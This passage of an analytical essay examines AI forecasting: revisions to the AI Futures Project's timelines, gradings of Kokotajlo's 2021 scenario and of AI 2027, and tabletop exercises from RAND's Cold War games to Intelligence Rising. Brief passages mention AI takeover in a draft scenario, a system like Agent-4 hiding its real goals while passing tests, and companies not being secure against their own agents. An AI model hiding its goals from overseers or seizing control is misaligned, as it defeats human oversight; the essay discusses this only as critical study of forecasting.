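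The April 2026 update then moved the forecasts earlier, partly because of a new version of METR's time horizon measurements. AI Productivity (2026) reported that the project's headline median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's own from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland's overall median in April 2025 had also been 2030, but for the stricter milestone, so he had not quite returned to his old view.

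A shift of about eighteen months within a single quarter is large for an event only a few years away. It suggests that the authors move their dates earlier or later as the evidence changes, and that readers should not give much weight to any one version of the dates.

### Growth from outside and growth that feeds on itself

Kahn and Wiener chose their growth rates for national output in advance, and nothing in their projected economy could change the rates. Errors in such a projection build up slowly. If the rate is one percentage point too high, projected output after thirty-five years is about 40 per cent too large, which is a large error but leaves a recognisable economy.

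In the takeoff model, the rate of AI progress depends on how far AI has already advanced. The model can therefore represent a technology that speeds up its own development, which a model with a fixed growth rate cannot do. If AI does come to do most AI research, a projection with a fixed rate will be wrong whatever rate is chosen. World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, had already used feedback loops in 1972.

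Small differences in the inputs can now lead to large differences in the result. The horizon becomes infinite in 45 months if each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, but reaching even Lifland's finite threshold takes fourteen years if each takes 10 per cent more. Such curves are hard to tell apart with eleven data points.

Only part of the acceleration in Lifland and Jurkovic's model comes from feedback. AI's help with research is a feedback loop, but the forecasters chose the assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, much as Kahn and Wiener chose their growth rates. The more important difference from the older practice may be that the team published its code. This allowed a physicist working in spare time to find mistakes in the model within three months, and the team to find more itself.

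### Did the models produce the story's dates?

Kokotajlo and Lifland take the most important date, March 2027 for the superhuman coder, from the scenario and calculate onwards from there, rather than deriving it from the team's models. None of the medians in the timelines supplement is March 2027, though 2027 is one of the most likely years in all of its models. The scenario's website describes the supplements as explaining why AI 2027's dates are plausible, which is a more modest claim than saying the dates were calculated.

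The story's dates after March 2027 are closer to the calculations. The takeoff model's medians are July 2027 for the superhuman researcher and November for the superintelligent one, and the story places them in August and November. For general superintelligence, the model's median is April 2028, but the race ending reaches it in December 2027. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland say such differences arose because they kept adjusting their forecasts after locking in the story's sequence of events. The revenue figures also differ. Dean projects 45 billion dollars for the leading company in 2026, while the scenario's own panel shows 35 billion.

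These mismatches make it less likely that the team tuned its models to give the story's dates, since tuned models would presumably match them. More likely, the team developed the story and the models together, using trends to shape the early chapters and later calculations to check a plot that already existed. Kahn and Wiener followed a stricter order, choosing their statistical baselines first and then building the standard world from them.

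As a result, the team can revise the model without changing the story. Since April 2025, the team has moved its forecasts by years, first later and then earlier, but the superhuman coder in the scenario still arrives in March 2027.

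## Grading dated AI predictions

The scenario's dates don't change when its authors change their minds, so anyone can compare them with what happened. A scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 had already been compared with events in this way.

### The scenario that stopped at 2026

More than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, described the next five years as realistically as he could. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and went on in the same way. In outline:

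- **2022:** Chatbots are fun to talk to but erratic, and excitement builds.
- **2023:** The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn it back within about a year.
- **2024:** Companies refine their models instead of training much bigger ones. Excitement fades, the chip shortage eases, and AI propaganda spreads.
- **2025:** AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. Researchers now care more about letting models run for longer than about making them bigger.
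- **2026:** AI assistants finally become useful, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly, and the internet has split into territories with their own censorship and propaganda.

Kokotajlo expected events to diverge quickly from his scenario. He asked anyone who later held that against him to produce an equally detailed story written in 2021 that had done better. Hardly anyone had written one, so there is little to compare his scenario with. Muehlhauser had much the same problem when he assessed Kahn and Wiener's list.

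At first Kokotajlo said only that he was ending *What 2026 looks like* at 2026 to get feedback before writing about 2027. He explained in a later note that AI took over in his draft of 2027. He found that part difficult and confusing to write, so he published the earlier years and never finished the 2027 section. He suspected that many readers who thought advanced AI was more than twenty years away had found the story about right without noticing where it was heading. The published part therefore ends just before the events that he and those readers would have disagreed about.

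### How reviewers marked it

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader picked out 35 claims about the first three years and marked each one.

| Year | Claims | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The reviewer printed totals of 8 and 6 for the unclear and wrong claims, but the rows add up to 9 and 7.)

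The reviewer spent about an hour on the marking, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Lifland, who would soon publish *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. By the third year, the share of predictions marked correct was close to the 45 per cent that Albright's panel gave Kahn and Wiener's list after thirty-three years. The two figures are not really comparable, because most of Kokotajlo's claims concern a particular year, while an innovation on the older list could arrive at any time before 2000.

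The reviewer also rated each claim's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. Every claim marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 out of 2 for correctness, compared with 0.82 for Isaac Asimov in an earlier study that used the same scale. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, and Kokotajlo less than four.

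Reviewers disagree even about which predictions were best and worst. The reviewer thought the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models was one of the most impressive, but Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, objected that companies did train some bigger models that year. The reviewer considered the prediction that excitement would fade in 2024 one of the worst, but a commenter thought it completely right. The reviewer also praised Kokotajlo's figure for the largest training run, 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but first supported it with a model that had used about a fourteenth as many. A commenter then pointed out that Grok-2, at 3 × 10²⁵, was much closer. Given such disagreements, the 54 per cent could easily have been 45 or 65.

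Collier went through the story with Kokotajlo and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo had foreseen the American fight with China over chips, though he put it in 2024 and it began in 2022. He had also described what he called bureaucracies, groups of AI agents that call on one another and check one another's work, which companies now build. He was too cautious about chatbots, which by his account already have billions of users. But he overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories, and the separate internets he predicted for different political camps never appeared.

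Scott Alexander was even more generous in *Introducing AI 2027*, writing that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listing the exceptions. One was Diplomacy, which an AI called Cicero played well in 2022, three years earlier than the story predicted. Kokotajlo told Collier that Cicero was "kind of cheating", because it matched human players only while they didn't know they were playing against a machine.

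He correctly predicted that AI agents would become usable in 2025, but he thought companies would train language models on games, and they used coding, mathematics and web-research problems instead. A tally of hits would count this as one right answer and one wrong one. The wrong one may matter more for later forecasts, because a forecaster who misunderstands how agents learn could easily misjudge what they will learn next.

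The propaganda prediction is harder to grade because hidden influence is hard to rule out. Kokotajlo thinks he was probably wrong, but he also thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone realising, since people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

The reviewer had the impression that the specific technical claims did better than the claims about society. Kahn and Wiener also did best on computing. This pattern casts some doubt on the later chapters of *AI 2027*, which depend heavily on what governments do.

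### The first grading of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the 2025 chapters of their own newer scenario in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, they estimated a pace ratio, the actual speed of progress divided by the predicted speed. A ratio of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was half as fast as predicted.

SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real reported software problems, shows how such a ratio works. In the scenario, the best score rises from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points. The simplest calculation divides the actual gain by the predicted gain, which gives a pace ratio of 2.5 ÷ 13, or 0.19.

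That figure depends a lot on when progress is measured. By December the best score was 81 per cent, a gain of 9 points in about nine months, or 1 point a month. If "mid-2025" means the end of August, the scenario expected 13 points in five months, or 2.6 points a month. The ratio of actual to expected progress is then 0.38, twice what it was in the summer.

| Quantity | In the scenario or its model | What happened |
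|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | a rising curve | 1.04 times the expected pace, or 0.66 on another curve |
| Computing power | rapid growth | mostly on schedule, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
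| How much AI speeds up software research | a rise during 2025 | at the end of 2025, about what the authors had assumed for its beginning |

The two ratios for the time horizon compare the same measurements with different predictions. Progress was on schedule relative to a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It was well behind the curve on the graph the team originally shared, but that curve contained an error. The first comparison is a better test of the model, but a reader in 2025 who wanted to know what the team predicted would have looked at the graph.

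The last row is also awkward, because the AI Futures Project later concluded that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. When Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. Suppose Lifland and Kokotajlo thought AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start of the year and expected 1.3 by the end, but the true figures were 1.0 and 1.15. AI's help would then have grown three quarters as fast as they expected, or only a quarter as fast if measured from their original starting point. The project suggests that its grade for this item may be unfairly harsh. Even so, overestimating the starting point is an error, and a lower starting point delays everything that depends on AI's help.

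Lifland and Kokotajlo had to decide how to average the results into a single number. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. All fifteen together had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. Averaging within each category first, and then across categories, gave 58 to 66 per cent, and they settled on roughly 65.

An invented example shows why the two methods differ. Suppose seven predictions about computing power each have a ratio of 0.9, and four other categories each contain two predictions with ratios of 0.5. The average of the fifteen predictions is 0.69, but the average of the five categories is 0.58. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging by category because they were mainly unsure what AI could do with a given amount of computing power. That reason is sensible, and they probably didn't choose the method to flatter themselves, since it made their scenario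 look less accurate.

They thought most of the qualitative claims were on schedule. As predicted, companies advertised agents as personal assistants, but few people used them. Coding agents began to change how programmers work, though less through Slack or Teams than the scenario had suggested. The main miss was how close the race between companies would be. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads by three to nine months, but they put the actual lead at two months at most.

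These marks are less impressive than they seem. The authors concede that the passage on how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. They also predicted that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Gemini telling a user to die, would not happen again unless a user prompted them. They call the later "MechaHitler" incident a potential counterexample because it was partly prompted and partly not. An outside judge might well have marked the prediction wrong.

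### Stretching the calendar

The pace ratio's main use is to adjust the scenario's later dates. The scenario starts in April 2025, so an event set 24 months later falls in April 2027. At a pace ratio of 0.65, the event would take 24 ÷ 0.65, or about 37 months, and happen in May 2028. The lowest and highest averages, 0.58 and 0.84, give about 41 and 29 months, so the choice of average alone can move the event by a year.

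Lifland and Kokotajlo apply the same method to the takeoff, which the story spreads over 2027. That year begins 21 months after the start and ends 33 months after it. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029, which are the dates they publish. But they expect computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years, and when they allow for this with their newer model, they get mid-2028 to mid-2030.

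A constant ratio works only if every later stage is slower than predicted by the same factor. In *AI 2027* the later stages are fast because AI does more and more of the research, and that had hardly begun in 2025. The 2025 ratio therefore mostly measures how fast people make progress.

The accelerating curve from the project's first model, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last, makes this clearer. At a pace of 0.65, the first doubling takes 6.9 months instead of 4.5. Now compare two worlds that both start this way:

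| | First two doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling still takes 10 per cent less time | 13.2 months | 45 months |
| Every doubling takes the same time | 13.8 months | 69 months |

After more than a year, the two worlds are about three weeks apart, and nobody measures AI progress that precisely. By the tenth doubling, they are two years apart. The error could also go the other way if AI helps research more than the authors assumed.

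The political calendar doesn't slow down along with AI, either. The committee votes on Agent-4 in October 2027, 30 months into the story. If that interval is stretched to 46 months, the vote falls in February 2029, just after the inauguration of a president who does not appear in the original version. The stretched story would need different politicians and perhaps different laws, which can't be worked out by rescaling the dates.

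### The second grading

Six months later, in August 2026, the project raised its estimate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put progress at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, depending on the indicators and the averaging, and used 75 per cent for its calculations. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive in late 2027 and the committee would vote in August 2028, during a presidential campaign. The project itself dates the automated coder, its newer and somewhat easier milestone, to mid-2027 at 75 per cent, or early 2028 at 60 per cent.

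The project had also changed what it measured, so the increase of ten percentage points does not show that AI had sped up by that much. It dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly done well. Dropping the benchmark predictions probably raised the average, while dropping the computing predictions probably lowered it. The project also estimated separately how much public and internal AI systems speed up research. It did not grade the Chinese company's computing power because it lacked data.

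The indicators varied widely. AI's help with research was again far behind, partly because of the revised starting point. The worst miss was public attention to AI, which showed no increase in the survey the authors had chosen. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier. A commenter replied that the authors mostly meet people who care about AI, and that he trusted the survey more. One author accepted this as a general rule. A more damaging objection to the ratio is that public attention doesn't make AI improve faster, so it doesn't belong in an average used to predict when AI will automate coding.

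The early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, held up well, but the mid-2026 chapter, in which China wakes up to AI, did not. The project saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged its companies' AI projects or was giving heavy priority to buying chips. It stood by the story's claim that Chinese models would be about six months behind, though the gap was four months on one index of capabilities. It also found that OpenAI and Anthropic were less secure than the story describes, because they were not secure against their own AI agents.

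Kokotajlo thinks these results show that the world is roughly following *AI 2027*, only more slowly. But he moved his own forecast by just one month in response to the 75 per cent figure. That small change seems about right, because the figure depends so much on what goes into it.

### Outside checks

Kokotajlo and Lifland have a stake in how accurate their scenario proves to be. Other people have checked it, and some got rather different results from the same facts.

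*Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader's review from October 2025, concluded that the scenario's mid-2025 predictions had come true only weeks late. It credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but that score came from letting the model make many attempts in parallel, and a commenter doubted that it should count. The scenario predicted 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. An AI agent scored 70 per cent in early October, but on a revised version of the test.

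Other commenters pointed out that a month is a long delay for a prediction made only four months ahead. If something takes five months instead of four, the pace ratio is 0.8. At that rate, the events the scenario places in January 2027 would happen in June.

The most systematic outside check is *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which a man or woman working on corporate AI projects in Hamburg posted on LessWrong, an online forum, in April 2026. The tracker follows 53 predictions:

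| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

A supporter and a sceptic could both quote this table accurately, because the percentage depends on which predictions are counted. The first three groups contain 27 predictions, or 51 per cent of the total. That share rises to 61 per cent without the nine that are not yet testable, and to 87 per cent without the "emerging" group as well.

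The tracker's author has no connection with the project but uses the project's own grading as one reference point, so the two are not fully independent. The author's main finding is that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The example given is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before the story's Agent-2 was due to have such skills. But finding software flaws is also a capability, so a simpler reading is that AI has improved faster at hacking than at some other things. Oddly, the author also describes most capability predictions as running late, though only four of the 53 have the status "behind".

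Graders have had similar trouble with *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay of June 2024 in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and a race between the United States and China. *How did Leo do?* (2026) used Claude to check the essay's main claims against the evidence. Counting correct predictions could not have revealed that the evaluation neglected the race with China, which is central to the essay. Readers objected, and the evaluators added a section on it.

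The grade also depends on how a prediction is worded. Aschenbrenner expected openly available models to fade, but two years later the best of them were only months behind the leading models. That looks like a clear miss, unless he meant only that the best models would stay private, which they have. His prediction for 2027 still has more than a year to come true.

AI can mark predictions cheaply, but a person should check its marks. The reviewer of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario tried using OpenAI's o3-mini without web access. Its marks differed from the reviewer's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, and it marked one prediction for 2030 as if that year had already passed. Newer systems would presumably do much better.

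None of these checks shows whether other people could have predicted the same things. A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, comes closer. It asked 421 people to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, analysed the survey with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
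| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

*AI 2027* was therefore not alone in overestimating SWE-bench scores and public attention to AI. Its revenue forecast was much more accurate than the respondents', although its authors were writing somewhat later and knew more. The respondents were hardly typical, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X.

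Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80 per cent sure contained the answer. On average across the seven questions, about 77 per cent of the ranges contained it, so respondents were well calibrated, far better than Kahn and Wiener. For revenue, only 58 per cent of the ranges did. Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60, 30 and 65 per cent for three kinds of risk, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The resulting Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50 per cent every time, though three questions are far too few to judge forecasters by.

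### Agreement about the near future

Dated predictions are an improvement on the older practice. Albright's panel graded Kahn and Wiener's list thirty-five years after publication, while Lifland and Kokotajlo published their first grades within a year, including a correction to one of their starting estimates. Because the predictions contain numbers, outsiders can also disagree about exactly how late they are.

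People with very different views of the future often agree about the next year. In the survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform people by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Accurate predictions about 2025 are therefore weak evidence for either view.

A sceptic commenting on *Checking in on AI-2027* located the disagreement at the same point. Their technical expectations hardly differed from the scenario's until the start of 2027, but they doubted Agent-2, the system with which AI research begins to run largely by itself. Similarly, Kokotajlo's readers in 2021 agreed with a story that stopped just before the takeover.

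There is no good measure of how much AI already helps with research, which would be the best early evidence about 2027. For coding alone, a METR study found that AI made people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that it made them about 4 times as fast, and Kokotajlo's estimate is 2 times.

The project now uses this number to predict when AI will automate coding. In the simplest version of the prediction, the number's excess over 1 doubles every five months until the number reaches 20. If the number starts at 2, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If it starts at 4, this takes 13 months, and if it starts at 1.04, 44 months. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would know by the end of 2026 whether the takeoff was about to begin.

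Some of the later claims may be impossible to grade even after their dates have passed. If a system like Agent-4 hid its real goals and nobody caught it, a grader checking the September 2027 chapter would see an AI that passed its tests, just as if its developers had succeeded in giving it the goals they intended.

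## From RAND's political games to AI tabletop exercises

Kokotajlo and his colleagues could extend a trend in computing power, but they couldn't use a trend to predict what a president would do when a worrying memo about an AI system reached the newspapers. To work out the strangest months of their story, they ran tabletop exercises, structured games in which people play governments, companies or other actors as a scenario unfolds. RAND ran similar games in the 1950s, and its staff disagreed sharply about what they could learn from them.

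### Two Cold War Games

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) describes two rival designs at RAND, both called the Cold War Game. Mathematicians, including Olaf Helmer, known for the Delphi method, built the first in 1954. Helmer hoped to use the game to make predictions. He thought that if one player followed a given American strategy and the others reacted much as real countries would, the outcome should show where that strategy would lead.

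The players jointly ran nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and a table gave the effects of a hydrogen bomb. At the lowest level of attack, a country not recently bombed could lose half its capital and 30 per cent of its people and forces. Helmer let political experts help set up the model but did not want anyone to rely on intuition during play. In one early run, the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who ran an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied both countries.

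RAND's social scientists thought this was hopelessly unrealistic. Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier and two colleagues designed their own version, and RAND played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two rounds were trials of a few days. In the fourth, thirteen people, including three senior diplomats from the State Department, played nearly full-time for a month.

In that round, one team played the United States, one the Soviet Union and one Western Europe. A typical move went as follows:

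1. A team wrote down what its government would do and on what date. It could add its reasons and what it expected to happen next.
2. The team named the other teams that should know about the move. The referees could overrule this, leak part of the move or pass on something false.
3. The referees judged whether a real government could make the move, given its laws and its weapons. The team could argue with them.
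4. The other teams responded in an order that the referees chose.

The Soviet and European teams had to act as they thought their governments would. The American team could try any strategy and did not have to worry about voters or Congress. A separate group called Nature introduced events that no government controls, such as famines, inventions, riots and the deaths of important people.

Like a written scenario, the game started from a described situation and produced a dated sequence of events. It could also branch, because the referees could return to an earlier move, replace it with a different one and continue from there. But no single author decided what happened next. Nature also supplied the kind of event that Kahn and Wiener later left out of their surprise-free projection.

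Emery lists Kahn among the physicists who advised the teams in the fourth round of the game. This connects the best-known author of scenarios to RAND's games, but it does not show that he took his method from them.

### What the designers claimed

The social scientists mostly denied that their game could predict anything. They thought culture, psychology and emotion drove politics, and that nobody could reduce them to a formula. Joseph Goldsen, who played on the American team, noted that governments act on incomplete information, accept different levels of loss, and sometimes discover years later that a defeat helped them. He therefore saw no precise way to score the results. Goldhamer wrote in his 1954 plan that the game was meant to clarify ideas through discussion, not to test strategies quickly and effectively.

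They did not hold to this completely. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) lists testing a strategy before it faces real events as one of the game's benefits, along with education and finding new research problems. But such a test is of little use unless the Soviet team responds roughly as Moscow would, so this benefit depends on a prediction. Kahn and Wiener had the same problem when they said that their scenarios predicted nothing.

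Unlike the mathematicians' players, the social scientists' players never used nuclear weapons. W. P. Davison of RAND recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. Emery argues that the realism of the social scientists' game engaged players' emotions and so their moral judgement. That is plausible, but the two games differed in many other ways. For example, the mathematicians' players could see one another's boards, and each ran parts of many countries, which made it hard to identify with any one country.

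Four rounds are also very few. If a quarter of all such games led to nuclear war, the chance of seeing none in four would be 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent. Reid Pauly's later study of 26 political games at MIT, which adopted RAND's design, is better evidence. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of those games. Pauly also found that diplomats, officers and professional strategists were more reluctant to do so than other players, which suggests that the outcome depends partly on who plays.

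### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build very advanced AI. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried a role-play on the subject in July 2017, and the game's developers date it from 2018. Until mid-2019 it had no fixed structure. A five-day workshop in Oxford late that summer turned it into a tabletop game with turns and rules, and an online version followed in 2020.

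Four teams play two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances depend on which others. Teams commit to their choices before they see anyone else's, and they can keep some of their own secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power, and sometimes rolling dice.

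The top of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues look back on 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024. They report reviewing the literature on traditional war games when they designed their own, and they credit Kahn with pioneering scenario analysis, so their game draws on the older practice in general. Its secret moves and powerful referee resemble those of the RAND social scientists' game, but they do not trace these features to it.

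The study relies mainly on the memories of three facilitators, who had all helped to design the game and are also among the study's authors. Each of them listed what seemed to recur. They had written notes on only 17 of the games to jog their memories, plus reports to clients for about a quarter. A fourth author, who had not run any of the games, then led a session in which the three grouped their answers into twelve clusters. Among the patterns they found are these:

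- Teams hack one another to steal research, and many say one thing in public and do another in secret.
- Companies urge governments to take safety seriously but neglect it themselves until late in the game.
- Several teams often reach radically transformative AI in the same final turn.
- A bloc that is losing the race sometimes attacks the leader to stop it from deploying its system.
- Governments respond to the last problem while companies are already creating the next one.
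- Few games produce an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and players often break the ones that exist.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give few counts, so a reader can't tell whether "often" means 20 games or 40.

These findings are about how people play. The games provide no evidence about how real AI systems behave, because the technology tree fixes what AI can do and dice help decide whether it is safe. Readers of a summary can easily miss this. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported the developers' warnings that technology firms neglect safety internally and that governments that fall behind sometimes turn to force. In the games, each firm or government was usually a group of two or three people around a table or on a video call.

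### The AI 2027 exercise

The exercise that the AI 2027 team offers to the public is much shorter than RAND's game.

| | RAND, fourth round | Intelligence Rising | AI 2027 exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A month | About 4½ hours | 4 hours |
| Usual number of players | 13 | 8 to 12 | 8 to 14 |
| Who they play | Three governments or groups of governments | Two governments and two companies | Governments, companies and the AI systems |

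RAND's fourth round took about 2,000 person-hours, if each of the thirteen people worked 160 hours that month. A full session of the AI 2027 exercise takes 56 person-hours. Nobody can learn the details of French coalition politics in an afternoon, and the players at RAND had specialists to consult. But a short exercise is practical to repeat, and Kokotajlo's team ran about 25 while writing the scenario.

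Participants in this exercise also decide the AI systems' goals and actions. They work from a short list of goals, since nobody could write down everything a real system might pursue. The AI follows human intentions in some sessions and is misaligned in others. Because participants choose its goals, the share of sessions with a misaligned AI is not evidence of how likely misalignment is.

The organisers report that most sessions end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games end in a third world war. The published scenario includes cyberattacks, but no invasion of Taiwan or world war in either ending. The sessions therefore seem to have produced a wider range of futures than the scenario describes.

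A reader of *AI 2027* can't tell which of its events came from the tabletop exercises, which came from extrapolating trends, and which Kokotajlo and his co-authors had in mind from the start. They could have made this clear by briefly recording, after each exercise, what they had expected to happen and what they rewrote.

### Whether games find what an author would miss

Opposing players in a game have their own plans and good reason to hide them, whereas an author who writes both sides of a conflict knows what each is planning. The best example from RAND is the Soviet team's decision to modernise its forces while pursuing a peaceful foreign policy. Without an obvious threat to unite them, the NATO teams began to doubt their whole strategy for a war in Europe and became unwilling to pay for it. Their discussions led to an analysis of how the United States might share nuclear weapons with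 its allies, which Goldsen's team considered one of the most useful results. In Intelligence Rising, theft of research late in the game frequently surprises players, even though it happens in most games.

Players can also be less imaginative than an author. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that people in government roles struggled to think of inventive regulations. Many players resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future, which an author working alone could have tried out. The researchers also say that international relations experts would have expected many of the recurring patterns they found.

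Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, observed that players of a game with rigid rules can't normally explore a branch that its designers left out. Intelligence Rising combines open-ended policy actions with a fixed technology tree, so players can invent a treaty but not a new kind of AI.

The claim could be tested fairly easily. RAND's rules allowed teams to write down what they expected each move to lead to, and the referees could require it. Organisers could compare those notes with what the other teams did to get a rough measure of how often a game surprises its players. They could also ask a lone author to list likely moves beforehand and check that list in the same way.

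### Players, facilitators and the opening script

It is much harder to show that games are evidence of how real governments and companies would behave. The players are an unusual group. All five conference games in the Intelligence Rising study took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and care about AI risk. In 39 of the 43 games, at least some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard this as a source of realism but acknowledge that their players were mostly young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America.

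The facilitators say they have become more willing to accept that China might win an AI race, especially if it first agrees to respect the autonomy of Western states. This is partly because players who represent the Chinese government tend to take AI safety seriously. But few of those players can have had much experience of how that government works, so the facilitators mostly observed how Westerners interested in AI imagine it. The facilitators admit that a confident portrayal may be inaccurate.

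Some results come partly from the facilitators and the rules. According to the study, AI companies are easier to nationalise in China than in the United States, but facilitators made American teams pass extra checks first, to represent opposition in Congress or the courts. The designers also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and companies usually did race ahead. Both assumptions are reasonable, but repeating the game does not make them more likely to be true. The 43 games are also not independent evidence, because the same three people ran them and compared notes along the way.

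One result is harder to explain in this way. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy radically transformative AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever chose to wait, although many of the players worried about AI safety in real life. This is some evidence that competition can override people's own convictions. But it is weaker because the question usually came at the very end of the game, when a team, unlike a real company, had no future in which to benefit from waiting.

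The opening script also guides the players. The page about the AI 2027 exercise mentions a race that "appears to be tightening" and says that major governments "will consider extreme moves" after April 2027. Anyone who reads this before playing knows roughly what story to expect. In *AGI Animals Wargame*, the group Sentient Futures describes running the same exercise once unchanged, then replacing the script with one about animal welfare. It chose players for their potential influence on the animal movement and added roles such as meat companies and campaigners. The result was presumably a game about animals, because the organisers had chosen its main problem beforehand.

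These difficulties are not new. Shubik and Brewer reported the complaint that free-form games are unscientific because nobody can replicate them. Three years later Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, still listed validation methods among the problems that needed work before games could be used for forecasting. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising now suggest that other teams develop their own AI games and compare the lessons. A pattern that appeared under different rules, facilitators and players would be much more convincing.

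### Training decision makers

Plenty of evidence shows that political games make an impression. In the MIT games, about 65 per cent of the participants surveyed reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement. One student, a committed Democrat who had played the United States, said he sympathised with the Republican Secretary of State John Foster Dulles for the first time in his life. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) quotes a 2003 letter in which Colin Powell, then Secretary of State, praised "exceptional political games" about the Middle East and Korea at the State Department's training institute.

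None of this shows that players make better decisions afterwards. The Sigma games, which the American government ran from 1962 to 1967, are a discouraging case. Officials at the highest levels took part, and each game took almost 1,000 hours of work. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, treats the games as a warning about Vietnam but says they did not determine American decisions there.

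There is even less evidence for AI games. CSER, the Cambridge centre that helped to create *Intelligence Rising*, says on its page about the game that the purpose is to let decision makers test their assumptions. But of the 38 games in the study that were not at conferences, 22 were for students, trainees or academics and four were for AI companies. The list has no category for government departments, although it includes three "other" groups. The facilitators believe that players often changed their minds and became more humble about planning, but they call this an impression and leave proper evaluation to a separate study.

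Training can also become persuasion. The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates so that players would leave thinking real progress might be faster than they had expected. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game's speed than to those estimates. But players could not have known this at the time, and a game with the wrong speed would have felt just as vivid.

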